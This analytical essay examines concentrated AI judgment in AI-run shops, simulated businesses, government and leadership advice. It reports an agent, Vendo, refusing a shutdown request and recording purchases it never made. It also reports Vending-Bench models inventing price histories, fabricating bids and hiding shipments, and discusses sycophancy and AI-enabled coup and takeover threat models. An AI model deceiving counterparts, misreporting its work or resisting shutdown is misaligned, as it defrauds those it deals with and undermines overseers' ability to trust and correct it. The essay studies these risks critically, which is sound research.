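In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the original AI-run vending business was running so well within six months that it became a bit boring. His company now offers a platform for AI-run businesses, so he has a commercial interest in saying so. A trial at Fortune magazine went less smoothly. About 25 journalists asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy items for a conference. It rejected a forged letter authorising an order, but it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything the night before the event.

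Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The refusal is less alarming than it looks, because the journalist did not own the business and an agent that gave up control to anyone who asked would be easy to sabotage. A better test would have had the owner make the same request.

In spring 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude. It gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the goods, advertised jobs, held about 20 interviews and hired staff. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna accepted the title of "de facto CEO" and described people at Andon Labs as its advisers.

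Andon Labs does more than advise Luna. It formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes an automatic monitor that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks them. Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

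The best-documented decision is a dismissal. Andon Labs announced it in August as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a person. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook, which The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes, required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. But the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory, and Luna excused the lateness for months.

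The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), which relays a report in Time, says that Luna first recommended a formal warning, after an Andon Labs employee prompted it to look for its policies. Luna recommended dismissal only after the Andon Labs employee said that several conversations about lateness had already taken place and asked it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Petersson admitted that this was a leading question. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

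So it is doubtful that the AI made this decision. Luna changed its recommendation after learning new facts, as a good manager should, but it had also received a hint about what its supervisor wanted and may have been acting like one of Prendergast's yes men. Andon Labs later replayed the situation with seven models and said that most would have done the same. If the replays included the leading question, their agreement is weak evidence of what an AI manager would do alone. Asking the same models a neutral version of the question would show whether the facts or the hint changed the recommendation.

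Luna mostly erred by being too lenient and too hasty. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the original interview. Petersson worries that future models may have the opposite fault, because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly.

Luna's authority also had limits on the shop floor. Felix Carson, a shop assistant, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because that would leave the shop unattended. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Carson was what Hayek called the "man on the spot", and his small refusals prevented errors that would otherwise have appeared in Luna's record. He still called Luna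 a "decent manager", especially when staff needed time off.

Five months after the opening, Luna's $100,000 budget had fallen to $61,186. The founders had signed a lease at $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). If that budget had to cover the rent, the founders' lease explains most of the fall, and a human manager would have faced the same expense. But a visiting SFGate reporter found an empty shop with little worth buying, and wrote that its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

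Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by an AI agent called Mona that used Google's Gemini model. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that within weeks the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, mostly because of one-time setup costs. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection. By November it still made no profit. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days and that the AI's computing cost equalled or exceeded the takings on many days. Setup costs could explain a loss in the first month, but not one that lasted seven months.

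The losses count against the claim that these agents can already run a shop or café well, but they do not measure how much worse an AI is than an ordinary owner. New shops and cafés often lose money under human managers too, and neither trial included a comparable business run by a person.

### Simulated companies

Simulations allow that comparison, because people and AI systems can face the same market. In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a game based on the American car industry. Their 344 human players included students and senior bank executives. Each player ran a virtual car company, chose its products and prices, and tried to raise its market value without being dismissed by a virtual board. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, played the same game.

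The AI beat the best human players on most measures, including profit, and was particularly good at designing cars to suit demand while holding down costs. But the virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. The AI had optimised for the conditions it knew and coped badly with sudden shocks, such as the collapse in demand during the Covid-19 pandemic. The best students kept more room to adapt, while the top executives made a mistake similar to the AI's. The result fits Sah's argument about undiluted error, but it comes from one game with a model that is long out of date. The game's designers also chose how harshly the board would react.

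Vending-Bench 2, the most active simulation today, has no board. A model starts with $500 and runs a virtual vending machine for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, but this estimate is not based on a sample of human players.

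| Model, results to September 2026 | Average final balance | Share of the estimated human figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

These are large returns on $500 and a great improvement on Claudius's first months, but a newer model is not always a better manager, since Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Claude Opus 5.

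Some of the profit came from dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. None of the three colluded with rivals. Claude Opus 5 had earlier fabricated supplier bids while achieving a then-record result, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). An owner who judged these managers only by their bank balance would not have seen the dishonesty.

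Andon Labs moved the contest to real businesses on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email, and the AI could launch further agents to do the work. All 15 lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a funeral programme printing service that made two sales and lost $503, and a Christmas business that made four sales and lost $177.

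GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Over three days, a business that spends almost nothing will usually beat one that pays for advertising and waits for customers, so the ranking favored inactivity. The trial shows that current models can set up and run a business without a person approving each step. It is weaker evidence about their skill, because 77 hours is too short to tell whether a business is bad or just new.

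### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised that it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and free them from corruption. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, where it helped people obtain documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft.

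In law, Diella received much less than this. The president's decree made Rama, the prime minister, responsible for creating and operating a virtual minister, so he kept the legal authority. Under Albania's constitution, only people eligible to sit in parliament can be ministers, which excludes software. Gazment Bardhi, the parliamentary leader of the opposition Democratic Party, called the appointment unconstitutional. The decree weakens that objection, but only because it leaves Diella without an office. If the AI's recommendations took effect automatically, the objection would be stronger than before, because an official with no legal existence would in effect be awarding public money.

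When Diella was appointed, its known work was as an assistant on a website. The government did not explain who would review its decisions on tenders or how it would prevent people from manipulating them. These questions became more pressing in December 2025, when anti-corruption prosecutors investigated suspected bid-rigging at AKSHI and a court placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. The allegations concerned people, not Diella's decisions, but they bear directly on Rama's promise. An AI that awarded every contract would depend on the instructions and data its operators gave it, so a briber would need a contact only in the agency that runs the system, instead of in many ministries.

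Centralisation could also help honest auditors. If one system scored all the bids by a fixed, published method and kept a complete record, investigators could rerun any decision and see what had changed. This would require giving the record to a body that neither the prime minister nor the agency controls.

### Small stakes and human rescuers

Apart from the 15 short-lived businesses, the real trials tested an AI together with the people around it. A colleague stopped the onion contract, Anthropic staff removed the false chief executive, and Andon Labs found the forgotten handbook. When people step in like this, a shop's results overstate what its AI could do alone. If overseers recorded what the AI was about to do before each intervention and what that would have cost, they could calculate whether the checks saved more money than they cost.

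Small trials are also unlikely to reveal rare disasters. Suppose an AI running a shop has a 1% chance each month of making a decision that ruins the business. The chance that it gets through a year without one is 0.99¹², or about 89%, so a successful first year would be little reassurance. To be 95% confident that the monthly risk is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 months without a ruinous decision, which is 25 years for a single shop. Three hundred shops could provide the same evidence in one month, but not if they all ran the same model in the same calm market.

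Petersson recommends that large companies build a "shadow copy", an AI that makes decisions in parallel with the real managers but does not carry them out. This would cost little and put no one at risk, and a company could count how often the AI disagreed with its board and how often the AI turned out to be right. It would work best for forecasts and decisions whose results are soon known, such as how much stock to order, and less well for strategy. If the shadow AI raised prices and the real company did not, nobody would learn how customers would have reacted, and after a year of such differences the AI's plans would be based on decisions the company had never carried out.

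## A leader who governs through one AI system

In the shop and café trials, people near the AI caught many of its worst mistakes. A head of government could use AI to reduce the number of people in a position to catch such mistakes. A system at every official's desk could apply the leader's wishes to decisions the leader never sees, replacing the judgment of thousands of officials with one person's. The same system could also condense what the whole government knows into advice for the leader, and its judgment may then replace the leader's.

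### The president's will at every desk

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues in his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI could make a president's complete control of the American executive branch feasible for the first time.

His argument begins with the constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to "a President". Supporters of the unitary executive theory conclude that one person must control everything the executive branch does, mainly by being free to dismiss its officials. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) explains that in June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the court let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission and other "independent" agencies without cause.

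A president with this legal right still can't follow the work of nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most studious president has time for only 20 or 30 issues. Officials can also delay an instruction, misread it, or not know what the president wants.

A leader could use AI to monitor these officials. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees a choice between new working conditions and resignation, and the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, used an AI model to sort the replies. It later used AI to judge whether the work employees described was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the same technique would work on every memo and message, and could pick out dissent.

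AI could also tell officials what the president would want. Rozenshtein imagines "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. An official writing a rule on wetlands permits would run the draft through the model, which would compare it with the president's energy policy. The president would occasionally check a few of the model's decisions to keep it accurate. The bureaucracy would then no longer be an obstacle to legal control.

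The legal premise has grown stronger since the lecture, and there is a small precedent for the monitoring. The claim that the model would express the president's own will is the weak point. Suppose the model guides a million decisions a year and the president reviews five a day, or about 1,800 a year. If the model is right about 90% of the time, that sample measures its overall accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points. But if 1,000 of the decisions concern wetlands, the president will see about two of them. That is too few to show whether the model decides wetlands cases as the president would, so officials would be following the AI's guess under the president's name.

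The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* warns instead that automation will entrench the bureaucracy. It cites an April 2026 government inventory that lists 3,611 uses of AI, about half of them in operation or on trial. The inventory covers every kind of use, so it is better evidence of how fast agencies are adopting AI than of who gains control.

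### The power to refuse

Officials, soldiers and staff can have the power to refuse an order, by declining, delaying or exposing it, even without legal protection. Under Richard Nixon, the leaders of the Treasury and the tax service declined to use the president's "enemies list" to choose whom to audit. Point of Order notes that Nixon could have dismissed them both. They believed they had their own duty to the law, and the tax service had a strong tradition of independence.

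The most famous refusal is less certain. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In the popular version, Savitsky needed the consent of two other officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, withheld it.

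Historians dispute whether Savitsky gave that order and whether he needed anyone's consent. In Orlov's own account, Savitsky mastered his anger and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, which is not quite a veto. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came later, when American aircraft fired warning shots over the surfaced submarine and the captain could have mistaken them for an attack. Witnesses also disagreed about whether the submarines could fire without an order from Moscow. The B-59 incident is therefore weak evidence that one man's refusal prevented a nuclear war, but better evidence that a frightened commander may calm down if he has to talk to colleagues first.

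O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, explain how replacing officials with obedient AI agents would weaken or remove checks on government. An official who refuses an illegal order has some protection against dismissal, and one who obeys may face prosecution under a later president. Neither job protection nor the threat of prosecution gives an AI agent a reason to refuse. Officials also expose wrongdoing, as they did with the American abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, but a government would build its AI to keep secrets. AI agents could act before a court had time to stop them, and victims might not be able to tell which agency was responsible.

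An unlawful order can be much more likely to succeed when fewer people have to cooperate. Suppose one refusal is enough to stop the order, and each official independently has a 10% chance of refusing. An order that needs 20 officials succeeds 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If AI does most of the work and the order needs only two officials, it succeeds 81% of the time. Real officials influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but the gap would be large under many other assumptions.

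### Six systems already in use

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, most of them built for policing or surveillance. They followed each system through ten stages, from first idea to present state, and looked for features that help a government coerce people or escape oversight. They had expected democracies and autocracies to differ clearly, but found such features in both.

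They concluded that centralised systems, which the executive controls and which combine many sources of data, suit authoritarian use because fewer institutions can veto or limit them. The two most centralised were a police platform in Xinjiang, in western China, and Sfera, a face-recognition system in the Moscow metro. The city introduced Sfera for paying fares, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Russia's law on biometric data exempts law enforcement from its limits.

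Both systems belong to autocracies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of centralisation from that of the government. The study also left out features that might restrain misuse. Its finding about vetoes is a plausible reading of a few cases, and the Moscow case fits it well.

Dispersed systems have problems too. Flock Safety's cameras, which read number plates in more than 6,000 American cities, belong to a mix of businesses, residents and police forces. No one is clearly responsible for abuse, and the company can't detect it. Authority is widely spread, but few of the people who have it can check anyone else.

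A human reviewer may also have no real power to refuse. Lavender, an Israeli military system, recommended people in Gaza as targets. The army said analysts verified each recommendation, but according to investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, they spent about 20 seconds on each one, checking only that the target was male. The only system officials formally scrapped was Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud. The city had run a pilot, published the results and let outsiders audit it for bias.

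### Voters, officials and obstruction

Defenders of presidential control reply that it is democratic, because voters elect the president but not the officials who slow down the president's policy. Daily Journal's *The Unitary Executive Needs a Legislative Counterweight* sets out the argument that a power to dismiss agency heads puts their agencies under the president's control, and so under the voters' control. If that is right, an AI that applied the president's preferences to every decision would be the most democratic bureaucracy ever built. Rozenshtein states this conclusion but regards it as the theory taken to an absurd extreme.

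Resistance by officials can also thwart legitimate policies. If each of the 20 officials had a 2% chance of blocking a lawful order they disliked, about a third of those orders would fail (0.98²⁰ is about 67%). Voters could not hold those officials accountable, and people who had voted for the policy might never learn why it wasn't carried out. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a more responsive government would have significant benefits, and ask which kinds of friction are worth keeping.

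The democratic argument is strongest for lawful policy, such as how strictly to regulate wetlands. It fails for orders that would weaken the voters' ability to choose. A president who sends tax auditors after opponents makes the next election less fair, so voters can't rely on that election to correct the abuse. Elections are also a blunt check on a million separate decisions, and they put no pressure on a president who can't stand again. These limits support letting elected leaders set policy while keeping people in government who can refuse unlawful orders.

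### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could instead build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to, a proposal known as law-following AI. In the example with 20 officials, suppose an AI recognised and refused nine unlawful orders in ten, and two officials still had to take part. An unlawful order would then succeed 8% of the time, compared with 12% when 20 officials were involved. The AI might also obstruct fewer lawful orders, because it would have no political grudges.

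However, whoever writes the AI's rules could remove the refusal. One change to its instructions would take effect in every department at once and raise the chance of success back to 81%. A president who wanted the same change from officials would have to persuade or replace them one by one.

Somebody also has to decide what the law means. If the president's own lawyers decide, the AI will refuse only what they call unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about biased opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch. If the company that makes the AI decides, an unelected business gains a veto over government. Courts have a better claim, but they usually rule after the government has acted, and their rulings can conflict. Rozenshtein adds that nobody has yet worked out how to train a model in what "following the law" means.

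Narrow rules would avoid some of this. Congress could refuse to pay for any system that did not obey court orders, keep records and report certain abuses to its committees. Independent testers could look for hidden instructions that switched those rules off. But the president can veto such a law, and may interpret it narrowly if it passes. Even a well-designed system would miss some harmful orders, because many harmful orders are lawful. The tax officials had the law on their side, but a submarine officer who doubts that war has begun has to judge the facts.

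### An AI adviser who agrees

Jason DiNapoli, an American military lawyer, thinks the larger change will come from information flowing up to the president. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a private system for the Oval Office that would draw on classified and public data, assess options and give advice. He proposes several specialised agents instead of one, such as one for each Cabinet department, so that an invented fact in one briefing would not spread to the others. Separating the agents' data would help prevent this, but agents running on the same model would still share its tendencies in judgment.

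One of those habits is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) tested three leading models by challenging their answers to questions on mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases. They moved to a correct answer in 43.5% of all cases, as a good adviser should, and to a wrong one in 14.7%. The 14.7% figure is the better measure of harmful agreement.

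The problem is clearer in advice on personal matters. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments, users who received flattering replies became surer that they were right in a quarrel. They also trusted those replies more and rated them more highly. A leader who chose an AI adviser by how useful its answers seemed could easily choose one that flatters.

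In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, Marcus discusses a 2026 Princeton study in which people tried to discover a hidden number rule with an AI's help. People found the rule about five times as often when the AI chose its examples regardless of their current guess. Those using an ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those using one told to flatter.

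A little flattery may be enough to mislead even a careful person. According to Arkeus' *Delusional Spiraling*, a 2026 study by Chandra and colleagues simulated thousands of conversations between a chatbot and perfectly rational users. The users became confident in false beliefs significantly more often when the chatbot flattered them in 10% of its replies. CyberPeace, which also describes the study, gives the extreme case of a man with no history of mental illness who came to believe he lived in an artificial reality.

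Flattery weakens advice. Suppose a president's hunches are right 60% of the time and the AI's own analysis is right 80% of the time, but the AI sometimes ignores its analysis and agrees with the president.

| How often the AI agrees regardless | Chance the hunch is right when the AI agrees | Share of wrong hunches it challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 86% | 80% |
| 10% of the time | 81% | 72% |
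| Half the time | 69% | 40% |
| Always | 60% | None |

If half the time the AI agrees with a plan regardless of its merits, and the president takes it for an honest adviser, the president will be 86% sure of the plans it endorses, though they have only a 69% chance of being right. The AI's objections are as reliable as an honest adviser's, but there are half as many of them.

These studies have limits. Newer models have replaced most of those tested in 2025, and none of the studies measured advice to a head of government. Developers can also change a model's agreeableness quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users too much. A government with its own model could make it more flattering just as quickly.

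DiNapoli also raises the opposite danger, that a president might just do what the AI advises. He cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would overturn a decision they had planned because of AI advice, and 38% said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. SAP sells AI products, so it has an interest in such figures. DiNapoli asks whether the constitution requires the president to exercise independent judgment, but leaves the question open.

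### Why AI may make autocrats blinder

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI will worsen an old weakness of autocracies, which is that they struggle to find out when a policy has failed. Democracies can find out through elections, opposition parties and a free press, though all of these are imperfect. Autocrats suppress these sources and so rely on statistics that officials have reason to falsify.

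Machine learning, the method behind modern AI, finds patterns in data and applies them to new cases. An autocrat's government chooses the data and the goal and interprets the results, so the output repeats the ruler's prejudices while looking like neutral analysis. If the police train a system to spot dissidents using past arrests, it will flag the kinds of people they already suspect. Their next arrests will then seem to confirm that the system was right. The same bias occurs in democracies, but its victims there can protest and sue.

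Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, later called these arguments "plausibility claims" and described a test of them by Eddie Yang. Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a Chinese company's model for rating political sensitivity. People had censored themselves for years, so the data contained little of what they might write in a crisis. Training the system on more of the same data hardly improved it, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly.

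Yang's result supports the essay's main mechanism, that fear distorts the data and collecting more doesn't fix it. The result is narrower than the essay's conclusion, because the system's task was to detect sensitive posts, not to advise a ruler. It also suggests a remedy, because models trained on text from around the world have learned from a great deal that no single government censored. An autocrat who used such a model, and let it draw on what it had learned, might see more than the essay predicts.

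### Tiberius and Sejanus

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a different argument, that an AI could gain control of the ruler. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he observes that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while powerful subordinates overthrew or manipulated dozens. If one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the state. Harari thinks suspicious rulers are easy to manipulate, and that an AI could learn to do it. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he adds that an AI that had won over an American president would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press.

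In *Nexus*, Harari uses the emperor Tiberius to illustrate how an AI might win over a ruler. Tiberius left Rome for the island of Capri in AD 26. Sejanus, who commanded the imperial bodyguard, stayed behind and controlled who and what reached the emperor. He turned Tiberius against rivals and became the most powerful man in Rome. In AD 31 Tiberius had him arrested and executed.

According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius learned of the danger Sejanus posed from a letter that his sister-in-law Antonia sent to Capri by a trusted slave. He secretly gave command of the guard to another officer before he denounced Sejanus. Tiberius was saved by a source of information that Sejanus did not control and by soldiers who would obey someone other than Sejanus. A ruler who relied on a single AI system both to prepare briefings and to transmit orders might have neither protection.

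Harari's comparison has weak points. Sejanus was ambitious, but an AI would manipulate a ruler on purpose only if it were pursuing a goal, either its own or someone else's. A suspicious ruler may also distrust the AI, although a ruler who trusts no human subordinate has an unusual reason to prefer a machine. A divided government protects against manipulation only if its branches and the press judge independently. If Congress, the courts and the newspapers all relied on the president's AI model, they might accept the same false account.

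### Whether an AI would tell a ruler the truth

An AI adviser has no promotion to lose and no family to protect, so it doesn't have the fear that silences human yes men. This is a serious argument in its favour. An AI that read the sensors on the cracked furnace could report the cracks without worrying about its next job.

The AI system would still depend on its sources. An AI that read only the county harvest reports of 1958 would have reported a record crop to Mao. One that also had satellite pictures of the fields might have reported otherwise. As in Yang's experiment, AI can correct the ruler's picture when it has evidence that frightened people did not produce, but otherwise it can only polish their mistakes.

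The ruler also chooses the adviser. In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers who fear betrayal pick loyal but less competent advisers. Similarly, a ruler who dislikes an AI's answers can order engineers to retrain it or replace it with a more agreeable one. A ruler can intimidate the engineers, even without being able to intimidate the AI. An honest AI adviser is therefore most likely to last under a leader who already tolerates disagreement and so needs it least.

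An AI has one advantage over a minister, who knows what the leader thinks. The leader can ask it a question without revealing who is asking or which answer would be welcome. Staff could also ask each important question twice, once with the leader's opinion and once without it, and treat any change in the answer as a warning.

That advantage disappears if the government uses the same model to carry out the president's orders and to advise the president. A system like TrumpGPT learns to predict the president's opinion on every subject, which an honest adviser should ignore. Officials who ran their reports through it before sending them would also remove the disagreements the president most needs to read. A leader who wanted both obedience and good advice would have to use separate systems for each, train the adviser on different material, and let officials write to the president directly.

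## Is concentrated judgment a distinct risk?

A danger is a distinct risk if it can do serious harm when the better-known dangers are absent, and if the remedies for those dangers would leave it in place. A candle and a faulty kettle can each start a hotel fire, but they fail the second condition because sprinklers deal with both, so the owner hardly needs a separate plan for each.

### A lawful leader, a faithful AI and three suppliers

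In a hypothetical coastal city, the law lets the elected mayor decide on flood defences alone. She obeys the courts and will respect the result of the next election. She asks an AI model how high to build a sea wall. The model pursues exactly the goal she gives it, to save as many lives as the budget allows, and hides nothing from her. Three companies sell such models, and the city could switch between them in a week.

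The model recommends a five-metre wall, and she builds it. But its training records include few nights when a storm surge coincided with a river flood, so it has underestimated how often that happens. Nine years later the water reaches six metres and drowns 3,000 people.

Nobody seized power, the AI had no aims of its own, and the city did not depend on one supplier. The other failures could all still occur. The error affected the whole wall because one judgment set its height. The mayor may have received filtered information, if the city's engineers had doubts but saw nothing to gain from contradicting a plan she had announced. The council had no veto. The rival models had been trained on the same records and made the same error, so other coastal cities also built too low. Because the mayor governed through one AI system, she no longer employed the officials who used to draw up competing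 plans.

Suppose such a model sets the wall too low one time in ten. If independent engineers could delay the work and caught 70% of those mistakes, the risk would fall to 3%. A rival AI that caught only 20% of them would reduce it to 8%. The remedies for the other dangers would leave the risk at 10%, since the mayor already obeys the law, the AI pursues the right goal, and the city can change suppliers.

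The engineers might have missed the danger too, since many judges can be wrong together, as American intelligence agencies were in 2002. But concentrating judgment raised the chance of a flood from 3% to 10%. Elections would not have removed this added risk, because nobody noticed the mistake for nine years, and voters can't punish a mistake they don't know about.

The mayor is hypothetical, but airline cockpits come close to her situation. In most of the accidents that American investigators studied, a pilot failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error, even though the captains held their authority lawfully and wanted to land safely. A different aircraft maker would not have made their first officers speak up. The larger cases fit less well, because fraud explains much of FTX's collapse, Nissan's inquiry mostly concerned personal gain, and Mao ran a dictatorship.

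### Seizure of power

Many researchers who worry about AI and concentrated power fear that a small group will gain control that nobody else can contest. The most specific forecast is in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post linked to the newsletter of the research institute Forethought. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

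That figure holds only if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of both should put this danger at about 9% and add a separate estimate for other futures. The ranges are also wide, and they combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

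Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through an AI company's leader total only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the company gaining power and could step in.

Seizure of power and concentrated judgment share some causes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators have needed other people's cooperation, and that a leader with a loyal AI workforce might not. Replacing officials with AI removes both the people who could refuse to take part in a coup and those who could have told the leader that a plan was mistaken. Concentrated judgment can also make a coup easier, because a parliament used to asking the executive's AI for advice may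 be slow to see one coming.

But either can exist without the other. Suppose 24 people seize a country and argue over every decision, with errors that correlate at 0.2. By the formula for the effective number of judges, they are equivalent to about 4.3 independent judges. A lawful assembly of 500 members who all follow one model, with errors correlated at 0.9, is equivalent to about 1.1. The 24 rulers are the greater threat to freedom, but the assembly is more likely to make a serious mistake on a project such as a sea wall.

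Concentrated power and concentrated judgment call for different remedies. Davidson and colleagues propose setting rules for legitimate uses of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several bodies the means to prevent a coup. Rose Hadshar, one of those colleagues, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she also favours ensuring that several branches of government have the best AI systems. If every branch received the same model, a court could resist an unlawful order better than before, but its judges would share the president's blind spots.

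### AI with bad goals

Concentrated judgment makes misalignment more dangerous, since an AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend would do more damage if it alone made the important decisions. Sycophancy falls partly under each risk, because a model that flatters a ruler has learned something its makers did not want, and the flattery does the most harm when the ruler has no other adviser.

After developers have solved this problem, honest error and badly chosen aims remain. The mayor's model made a factual mistake. She could also have given it the wrong goal, such as protecting property instead of lives, and it would have pursued that goal just as faithfully.

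A good reply to this is that an AI with good goals would know its limits, tell the mayor to get an independent estimate and decline to settle the matter alone. Developers could train models to do this, and it would help. But a model can warn only about gaps it recognises, and nothing in the flood records showed that nights of combined flooding were missing. The mayor might also ignore the advice, which is useful only if the city still employs somebody who can give a second opinion.

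Some people doubt that these distinctions matter. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing an article on extreme power concentration, mentions two objections to separating human power grabs from AI takeovers. The first is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so observers at the time could not tell them apart. The second is that humanity would have lost most of the value of its future either way. This objection is strong when the loss is permanent, but it doesn't apply to a flooded city, which can build a higher wall if it learns why the old one failed.

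Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has raised an objection to governance by AI that would hold even if the AI made no mistakes. *Being Against Handoverism*, an essay on proposals to let AI systems take charge, quotes his reply to reports that his company favoured handing decisions to AI. Amodei wrote that defenders of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions for millennia. He doubts that promise, but thinks that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He did not extend it to narrower tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug.

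The essay discusses what democratic control of very powerful AI would mean in practice and argues that the AI companies have no real plan for it. Amodei's argument is also more about authority than judgment. If citizens freely vote to follow one AI's advice on every question, the arrangement is legitimate and they can withdraw their consent, but the country still relies on one AI's judgment.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

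Financial regulators already have rules for a sector that depends on the same few outside firms. In Britain, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", companies whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. That month, a survey by two of the three regulators found that about three quarters of financial firms were using AI, and that large general-purpose models accounted for about a sixth of the uses.

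*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) applies this approach to AI. Most AI rules concern whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented. A bank's system can meet all these standards while the bank depends on one outside model that it could not replace if the supplier withdrew or changed it. Shelby proposes that firms list the services that rely on AI, grade each by how important it is and how easily they could replace the model, decide in advance how much disruption they can tolerate, and rehearse a fallback.

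Shelby also describes a failure that ordinary monitoring would miss, in which a service is "continuously available and continuously wrong". Suppose a lending model scores applications correctly until the bank starts to attract a new kind of customer. The model still scores every application on time, so measures of availability look healthy, but its scores become less and less accurate. To catch this, a bank has to compare the model's predictions with what borrowers later do, and decide beforehand how large an error counts as a breakdown.

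The risk of depending on one AI system that may fail is close to the risk of concentrated judgment, and a fallback can reduce both. If a bank's loan officers regularly practise deciding without the model, the bank has a backup for outages and keeps some independent judges. If the fallback is a rival company's AI, the bank can survive an outage, but the rival may misjudge the same customers, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

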